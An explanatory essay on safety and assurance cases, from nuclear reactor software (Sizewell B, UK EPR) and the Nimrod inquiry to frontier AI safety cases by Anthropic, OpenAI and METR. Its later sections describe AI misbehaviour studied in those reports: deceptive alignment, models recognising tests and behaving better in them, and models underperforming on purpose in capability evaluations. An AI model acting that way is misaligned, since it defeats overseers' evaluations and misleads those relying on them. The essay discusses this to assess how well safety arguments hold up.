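| 4,602 tests without a failure | 7.4% |
| Both | 6.2% |
| Both, if the doubts simply multiplied | 0.9% |

The proof removes only about a sixth of the doubt left after testing. About 94 per cent of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Further tests cannot reduce this part, and even an unlimited number would leave a doubt of about 6 per cent.

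Multiplying the doubts left by the two legs would be a mistake even if errors in the specification and the oracle were unrelated. The assessor began with a 79 per cent belief that the program was good enough, and each doubt already reflects that belief, so multiplying them counts it twice. By Littlewood and Wright's formula, unrelated errors would leave a doubt of 3.2 per cent, about four times what multiplication gives.

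Their most encouraging example leaves 12 per cent doubt with either leg alone and only 4.5 per cent with both. They say a correct specification and a correct oracle are positively associated in this example, but the probabilities they list give a negative association. The oracle is 71 per cent likely to be right if the specification is wrong, and only 38 per cent likely if the specification is right, which is hard to believe of an oracle that testers derived from the specification. With a positive association of the same size, the formula gives a combined doubt of about 9 per cent, so the second leg removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two-thirds.

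A second leg can even reduce confidence. In another of their examples, the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident in the claim. Successful tests alone raise this to 99.96 per cent, and a successful proof alone to 96.6 per cent, but the two together give only 96.7 per cent. This assessor thinks the program has only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, so an attempt to prove it against a correct specification would almost certainly fail. The proof's success therefore suggests that the specification may be wrong, and the assessor's doubt about it rises from 0.03 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Littlewood and Wright were unsure whether real experts would hold such beliefs. The reasoning is still sensible, because a proof that succeeds more easily than expected is a good reason to reread the specification.

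### Sizewell B

Britain's best documented software safety case was for the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran identical copies of one program in four channels, with a simpler hard-wired system as backup. The Independent put the program's length at 100,000 lines. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister said the nuclear inspectors would not consent to its use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case.

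The inspectors did not think anyone could predict the program's failure rate by analysis, so they applied their "special case procedure", which required a case with several legs. Nuclear Electric had to show, among other things, that the requirements were correct, that the developers had followed an international standard, and that independent assessors had examined the finished program. In 1991 the inspectors judged that software meeting every part of the procedure might justify a probability of failure on demand of about one in 10,000, and that no available technique could justify one in 100,000.

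Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into its assessment as the supplier, Westinghouse, had put into development. Engineers reviewed the documents and the code. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes a further examination of the code with MALPAS, a tool that helps analysts compare a program with its specification. As the title suggests, the analysts were analysing a program that already existed, which is usually harder than analysing one designed with proof in mind.

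Testers also ran the complete system on simulated emergencies, each taking about five minutes. At that rate, the 4,600 tests needed for a claim of one in 1,000 take about 16 days of continuous running, and the 46,000 that Littlewood later mentioned take about 160.

A group of outside specialists in safety-critical software wrote that the demonstration that the program met its specification had gaps, so some errors might remain. The group's acting chairman, Brian Wichmann, asked whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric's Roy White replied that the safety of the reactor did not depend on the software working perfectly.

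The claim finally accepted for the software was one in 1,000. This supports White's reply, because the hard-wired backup had to reach one in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures gives one in ten million, which Littlewood and Strigini cite for the whole protection system. The multiplication assumes the two systems fail independently, but a mistake about what the reactor needs could affect both.

Some experts wanted statistically representative tests before the reactor was licensed, to gain more confidence in the same figure of one in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there was no objective way to settle whether the extra confidence was necessary. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in the figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Members of the study group suggested a legal test of "as confident as reasonably practicable",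 to match the legal test for risk. The authorities did not adopt it, but later British nuclear guidance requires that a team independent of the suppliers check the finished software and that the tests be independently assessed.

### The UK EPR

The next British design posed a much harder problem. It was the British version of the EPR, a French pressurised water reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. This is the proposed reactor mentioned earlier, whose protection system needed a pfd of one in a billion.

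The original design relied on two computer-based systems from different manufacturers. If each had achieved a failure probability of one in 10,000, the lowest that the inspectors had thought could be justified for software at Sizewell B, the pair would have reached one in 100 million even if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues had already written that extreme claims based on two independent programs were not believable. Their rule of thumb was that adding a second, different program makes a system about ten times more reliable, which here gives only one in 100,000.

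The British regulator also objected to the complexity of the design and to connections that let less important systems send data to the protection system. According to World Construction Network, it raised a formal "regulatory issue" about the control architecture on 16 April 2009. That November, it and the French and Finnish regulators, who were assessing the same reactor, jointly asked for changes.

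The designers, EDF and Areva, responded by adding a backup system that contains no software, making communication from the protection system to less important systems one-way, and claiming lower reliability for the computers. The regulator then closed the issue. A rough calculation shows how much a simple backup can help. Suppose two programs fail together once in 100,000 demands, and a hard-wired backup fails once in 10,000, as at Sizewell B. If the backup fails independently of the programs, all three fail together about once in a billion demands, and nobody has to show that any program is that reliable.

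The software still needs its own assurance case. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins was to verify the protection software with MALPAS, in the largest formal proof yet completed with that tool.

### Assurance 2.0

The assessors at Sizewell B had no agreed way to decide when a case was good enough. Robin Bloomfield, who was in the study group, and John Rushby have tried to supply one in Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building cases in the CAE style.

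Assurance 2.0 limits developers to five kinds of step. A step may make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, replace a claim with one about something equivalent, calculate one value from others, or connect a claim to evidence. Each step has a side-claim stating why it is valid. For example, the proof in the proof leg above is about the source code, but the plant runs the compiled program. Replacing a claim about the source code with one about the compiled program needs a side-claim that the two behave the same way.

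The complete argument has to be indefeasible, a term from philosophy meaning that the developer has looked for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the conclusion. The argument for the A300 monitor that blanked the pilots' displays would have failed this test, because the aircraft really did roll at a rate its designers had thought impossible.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can express confidence in a case, and they assess that confidence from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, reviewers check whether the argument is sound. The smaller claims must guarantee the larger one, as in a logical proof, and the evidence must be strong enough to pass a threshold. Reviewers can measure the strength of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

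A good version of the shutdown program might fail on one demand in 10,000, and a bad one on one in 1,000. The good version would pass all 4,602 tests with a probability of 0.63 and the bad one with a probability of 0.01, so a clean result is 63 times as likely from the good version. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the oracle cannot detect failures, the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.11. A clean result is then only six times as likely from the good version, which makes the evidence about a tenth as strong.

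Assessors can also put an upper limit on the doubt about a claim by adding the doubts about all the claims it depends on, as Littlewood and Povyakalo did for two channels. This is safe but soon becomes pessimistic as the number of claims grows. With 50 supporting claims, each 99 per cent certain, the doubt about the main claim could be as high as 50 per cent. Such figures are more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to approve a system.

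The negative perspective covers defeaters, which are reasons why the case might be wrong. People who build a case tend to look for evidence in its favour, so Assurance 2.0 requires them to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. Reviewers can then see what the developers considered and do not have to raise the same objections again.

The third perspective covers residual doubts, the defeaters that nobody can fully answer. The developer has to judge whether the risk from each is acceptable and record that judgment in the case. At Sizewell B, the disagreement over statistical testing would have appeared as a residual doubt, with the reason for accepting it.

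Bloomfield and Rushby's team has built a prototype toolset, Clarissa, to help with these assessments. Software can check that every step has a side-claim and that every defeater has an answer. It is much harder to tell whether a defeater is missing. In the shutdown case, someone would have to know that the chemicals behave differently during start-up and think to ask whether the specification allowed for it.

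## Evidence on whether assurance cases work

People who find a missing defeater usually know the system well and want to find fault with it. Supporters of assurance cases expect that writing one will encourage people to learn the system and look for faults. The evidence comes from accident inquiries, reviews of finished cases and a few small experiments. The best-known example is an assurance case that went badly wrong.

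### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a bay that contained a very hot air duct. The danger was in the aircraft's design, and according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed.

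The Nimrod's safety case should have exposed that danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases from 2001, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's figure for the cost, more than £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the case:

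| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| The bay has a system to detect and suppress fire | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 |

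If the last figure was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. The figure may have been for a single coupling, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers it far too optimistic.

Anyone who flew Nimrods could have corrected the statement about the duct. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

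BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished. The project team later classed the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports.

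Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this see a safety case as a record of what they already know, and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The 30-year record was also weak evidence of safety, because much of it came from a different design and operational profile. The manufacturer had fitted permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

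The project team was also under pressure to save money. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent in five years. A 1998 report warned that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work, but officials dismissed it as "emotive comment".

An expensive safety case can therefore be wrong about basic facts, and an independent adviser's signature may mean very little. The accident is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered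 risk cases and rejected them.

Inquiries also give a biased sample, because they examine a safety case only after an accident. If work on a case had led engineers to move the duct, there would have been no fire and no inquiry. We therefore can't tell from inquiries how often safety cases succeed.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 redundancy experiment with John Knight, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case also leads regulators to think like the people who wrote it, when they should be acting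 as opponents.

Leveson also warns of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. The term appears in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. The Nimrod case fits both criticisms. Hobbs (2015) adds in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

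Independent reviewers can correct the authors' bias only if they read the case and have some incentive to find fault with it. The Nimrod's adviser, for example, had not read BAE Systems' reports.

Another way to counter the bias is to require defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 does. This addresses the bias more directly, but authors may still record mainly the doubts they know how to answer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from real cases, and reviewers could use it to look for kinds of doubt that a case's authors missed. Recording a doubt also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The fatal Nimrod hazard was listed and numbered, but it was still open when BAE Systems handed over its work.

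The most important reply is that bias may be just as common without safety cases. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another discussion on the list, restates Leveson's claim as one researchers could test: people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe when they rely on a safety case than when developers must apply specific precautions and tick them off. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no difference in how assessors worked under the two systems, and knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment to both. This is one person's impression, but nobody in the discussion had better data.

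Compliance with prescribed practices also has a mixed record. Regulators approved the 737 MAX under a compliance-based system, although MCAS's requirements made the aircraft dangerous. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Microsoft spends more on security certification of its operating systems than on its own security measures, and believes certification is far less effective.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write a case only at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. Leveson has given regulators a good reason to choose reviewers who are hard to persuade. Neither she nor her critics have shown which system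 leads to fewer wrong approvals.

### Faulty reasoning in real cases

Reviewers can also check the arguments in finished cases for mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available cases and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. These were for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a radioactive waste store in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay rock formation, and European air traffic control as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty.

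| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(The reviewers later decided that one of the three items in the waste-store case was valid reasoning.)

Many of the mistakes were simple. The first case contained four reasons for the claim that the design of pilots' training was valid. Three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which is no evidence that the specifications were right. The argument in the whole-airspace case was that each region was safe and therefore the whole was too, but it omitted what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

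The small overlap between the reviewers' findings is more worrying than the totals. In the first case, 15 of the 29 mistakes were repeats of one faulty inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. All four mistakes that both reviewers found were of the same type as that inference. Reviewer A alone found ten of the 13 mistakes of other types, and reviewer B alone found the other three.

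We can use the overlap to roughly estimate how many mistakes both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of the ten mistakes that reviewer A found, or 40 per cent. If B found 40 per cent of all the mistakes, and B found eight, there were 20 in total. The reviewers found 14 between them, so both missed about six. The numbers are small and some mistakes are easier to spot than others, so six could be far from the truth. But approval by a single careful reviewer is still weak evidence that an argument is sound.

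These counts do not measure safety, because the reviewers examined only the arguments. The two air-traffic cases were also preliminary. Some systems are acceptably safe even though the arguments for them have many flaws, a point also made in the message restating Leveson's claim. The flaws leave readers with less reason to believe the system is safe than the authors suggest.

This kind of review takes a lot of expensive expert time, so *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, proposed using software to help. Language models could do some of this work. They can also draft cases, but that seems riskier. An informal safety argument, unlike a formal proof, has no checker to reject invalid steps, and a model that has only the design documents could produce a fluent case with the same errors as the Nimrod's. It is safer to ask a model for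 possible defeaters, because engineers can investigate each one and discard the bad ones, provided that they do not treat a short list as a sign that little is wrong.

### Methods that compute confidence

Some researchers have tried to replace reviewers' overall impressions with a calculation. An analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a level of confidence in the main claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods for NASA. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods, and the other three had no worked example they could test this way.

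One example concerned an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This is convincing only if there are no other serious hazards. The inventors assumed 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and their method gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the first figure:

| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
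|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Even if an assessor were almost certain that the list is incomplete, the calculated confidence in the system would still be 86 per cent. The cautious method described earlier, which adds up the doubts, would support no confidence in this case.

Another method could hide a serious problem among many minor ones. In an argument covering 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost certainly inadequate. The score for the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. The score should not depend this much on how finely engineers divide up the hazards, because that choice is largely arbitrary.

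Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for using any of the 12 methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not dispute the underlying theories of probability. They also did not criticise Littlewood and Wright's calculations for cases with two legs, which are meant for exploring how evidence combines, not as a general way to score a case.

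### Experiments and surveys

Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test these methods on people. In one, Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to rate the conclusions of short arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same conclusion again, their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The students' ratings differed from the formula's by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so the formula predicted a student's rating almost as accurately as the student's own earlier rating did.

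This result is encouraging for the formula, but the researchers had set its parameters using the same experiment. Also, if the students were wrong, a formula that agreed with them would be wrong too. The more useful finding for reviewers is how inconsistent individuals were, even on single steps of an argument, since a real case may have thousands of steps.

The other attempt was a survey of 21 safety experts after a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. None of the 21 had any data on its accuracy.

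NASA also sponsored two broader reviews. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases in different fields and surveyed ways of evaluating them. They addressed effectiveness in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), which Habli and colleagues cite for the many benefits supporters claim. Another NASA report, *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, explains that an explicit argument can "in principle" suit a particular system better than a general standard does. These are sensible reasons to expect assurance cases to help, but they don't show how much the cases help in practice.

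### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured whether assurance cases reduce accidents. Such a study would be hard because accidents are rare and most cases are confidential. If cases halved the accident rate, researchers would need about 70 accidents across two equally large groups of similar systems, one with cases and one without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. Industries that use safety cases also differ from others in their regulators, equipment and staff, so even a large difference in accident rates might have another cause.

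Testing whether cases help reviewers would be easier. Researchers could plant known flaws in a system's design, give some reviewers a complete case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count the flaws each group found. A third group could receive the case with a list of defeaters. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar with IronFleet's proof. None of the studies of assurance cases described here ran such an experiment, so they don't show whether a written argument helps reviewers notice a missing fire suppression system or reassures them that it is there.

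## Safety cases for advanced AI systems and their reviews

Developers of frontier AI systems have adopted safety cases without waiting for such an experiment. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system at or near the highest capability of its time, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described how a developer could use a safety case to justify releasing such a system. That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Both groups pointed to the method's long use in other industries. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, began researching safety cases the same year and has since helped write templates for several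 kinds of argument.

A reactor shutdown program has one job, so its specification can define failure. People use a frontier model for thousands of jobs, and no specification covers them all, so the early AI safety cases began with the harm to be avoided. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, which they defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

### Three kinds of argument

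Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments by what the reader has to believe about the system:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause the harm even if it tried, or if somebody using it did.
- **Safeguards.** The system might be able to cause the harm, but measures around it would prevent that.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause the harm but won't, because its dispositions are good enough that it behaves well even when nothing stops it from behaving badly.

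They added a fourth for later systems, in which people rely on advice from AI systems that they already have grounds to trust.

Claims of inability are the easiest to support with tests, because a failed attempt is direct evidence about what a model can do. A claim of trustworthiness is more like a claim that a program is perfect. The developer has to show that the model would not do harm in any situation it might encounter, and tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. A model also acquires its dispositions through training, so a reviewer cannot look them up in source code.

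### An inability case from start to finish

In late 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute, published a template for arguing that a model cannot add to the risk of cyberattacks. In a simplified example of such a case, a developer argues that its model would not help an amateur break into a water company's control computers.

1. **The threat.** The developer states who the attacker is, what he wants to do and what the model would contribute. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "An amateur with the model is hardly more likely to succeed than one without it" is specific enough.
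2. **Tasks that stand in for it.** Testers can't attack a real water company, so specialists build practice networks and choose tasks that the attack would require. The best choice is a task that every version of the attack has to include, because a model that cannot do it cannot carry out the attack alone.
3. **Tests of full ability.** A model may fail because it refuses, because it lacks the right tools, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, and none of these is inability. Testers therefore use a version without training to refuse, give it suitable software and many attempts, and ask skilled people to improve its performance. They also have to consider whether the model is failing on purpose.
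4. **The threshold.** Before seeing any results, the developer fixes the success rate at which the argument fails, say one attempt in 100. By the zero-failure formula, 300 attempts without a success support a rate below that, with 95 per cent confidence.
5. **The inference to real use.** The developer argues that the results will still hold once people outside the company are using the model.

The last step is the hardest. If 10,000 people each make one serious attempt after the release, a success rate just under one in 100 would allow nearly 100 of them to complete the task. To support a rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Other difficult steps in the attack may give the developer some margin, but an attacker might also hire someone or use other software to do the step that the model cannot complete.

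Easier tasks are a poor substitute for necessary ones because AI models sometimes solve hard problems while failing at easy ones. Failure at a simple task therefore does not show that a model would fail at a harder one. Test results also do not hold indefinitely, since users may find better ways of working with the same model months after its release.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise the Goemans template for leaving out part of this reasoning. One branch links evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument explaining the link. In the water company example, this would mean going straight from the test scores to the conclusion.

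### What developers have published

Anthropic has published the most complete arguments. In 2024 it released sketches of possible parts of a future safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a fuller attempt, which the company described as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, and argued that its conclusion would also apply to some future models.

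Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February extended this approach. Its case against sabotage began with what the company expected before testing, based on earlier models and the behaviour that training rewards, and then considered test results. METR (2026) again acted as reviewer, publishing an original and an updated review of the report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a separate sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to be changed to match the second. Reviews that arrive while a company can still change its document are more useful than the signature the Nimrod's adviser supplied.

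The misalignment argument in Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. Misalignment means that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. It is "pervasive" if it affects the model's behaviour generally and "context-dependent" if it appears only in some situations.

| | What Anthropic assessed | Its judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities that they can use covertly | Unlikely |
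| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| 3 | Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Low |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
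| 7 | The company has considered enough of the possible threats | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

The case combines all three kinds of argument: inability (claim 1), dispositions (claims 2 to 4) and safeguards (claims 5 and 6). Claim 6 is noticeably weaker than claim 5, so for the worst kind of misalignment the case depends mainly on claims 1 and 3. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. Any argument that the risk of catastrophe is much lower than this has to rely on claim 1, that the models are not capable enough to cause one.

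Claim 3 rests on four supporting claims. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately harmful training and an examination of how it trained these models. Like the two legs of the shutdown case, these reasons are not independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were well aligned, and Anthropic judged that partly by tests. If models can recognise tests and behave better in them, both "unlikely" judgments become weaker.

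Anthropic acknowledges this problem. Among the limitations it lists are that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, may have stronger covert abilities than it has measured, and may change suddenly in capabilities or dispositions as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well notice mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weakest as evidence if Claude is misaligned, which is the possibility the assessment examines.

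*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes how Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page report. Anthropic also retroactively worsened a rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in one of its safeguards that it had not noticed for eleven months. As with the Nimrod's ducts, the safeguard in use differed from the one the company thought it had. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. Readers of the earlier assessment could not have found the gap themselves.

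OpenAI has mostly published guidelines for making safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not cover a model's use inside or outside the company.

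Several senior managers would review each case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each could veto the training run, and the managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give reviewers a personal reason to read what they sign, but they would all work for the company that wants to train the model.

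OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. The evidence differs between stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's dispositions, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. Afterwards, it relies more on alignment. The internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

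### METR's review of the misalignment argument

On 20 October 2026 METR published its assessment of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

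Anthropic claimed that in July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

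A reviewer can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject most of the argument for it. The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the most serious finding, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose an assessor starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a reassuring result for 90 per cent of low-risk models and 60 per cent of high-risk ones. After a reassuring result, the assessor should still think there is about a 7 per cent chance that the risk is high.

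An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for every new model, and it gets harder each time. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research, so those tests could no longer show that a model lacked the ability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The reviewers' main reason for accepting the misalignment argument may therefore not apply for much longer, and safeguards and evidence about dispositions would have to replace it.

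### Hazards and context

Feakins and colleagues think the AI researchers borrowed the name of the safety case and left out most of the engineering. Clymer's and Buhl's groups justify the method by its record in other industries, so that justification fails if they do not use those industries' techniques. (Even a faithful copy would inherit the weak evidence that safety cases work.)

Their main complaint is that the safety argument for an AI system usually starts too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over many years, and a test that fires birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe. But in most of the AI literature, the developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start before training, with a list of hazards, a decision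 about how to eliminate or reduce each one, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

They also object to starting from catastrophe. A model that learns the wrong goal is a hazard however much damage it eventually does, and it is unclear why a developer should enter it in a hazard log only once it is likely to kill thousands of people. A definition limited to catastrophes also leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological harm that a flattering chatbot may do.

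The reworked example has the top-level goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal, it considers two hazardous events: the model having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims. For each event, the argument divides into what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, and evidence supports each part.

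For the weapons event, they also show how to record the remaining risk. The dangerous knowledge comes from the model's training data, which is too large for anyone to clean completely. Further training reduces but does not eliminate the chance of a harmful answer, and it may make the model more inclined to flatter its users. The developer adds another measure, and the person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including flattery.

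Unlike a list of test scores, the example makes it easy to see who decided what and when, but it is still only an outline. Its evidence comes from published research on the techniques, and a method that worked on one model may not have worked on the next. It covers two of many events, so it could not support its top-level goal without a further claim that there are no others. Much of the added evidence would also concern the development process, which the National Research Council's committee found to be only weakly related to a particular system's dependability.

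Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, make a related criticism about context. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They argue that a general-purpose model does not cause harm on its own, since harm also depends on the product that contains it and the people who use it. Their proposed case therefore joins four arguments:

- an ethical argument about how to balance safety against values such as fairness and privacy
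- an argument about the whole system, including the people who oversee it
- an argument for any model trained for a specific purpose
- an argument for any general-purpose model, based on its capabilities and safeguards

A hospital that uses a chatbot to help choose treatments would need the second and the fourth. Evidence that the model cannot help make a weapon would not show whether doctors will notice when it recommends the wrong drug.

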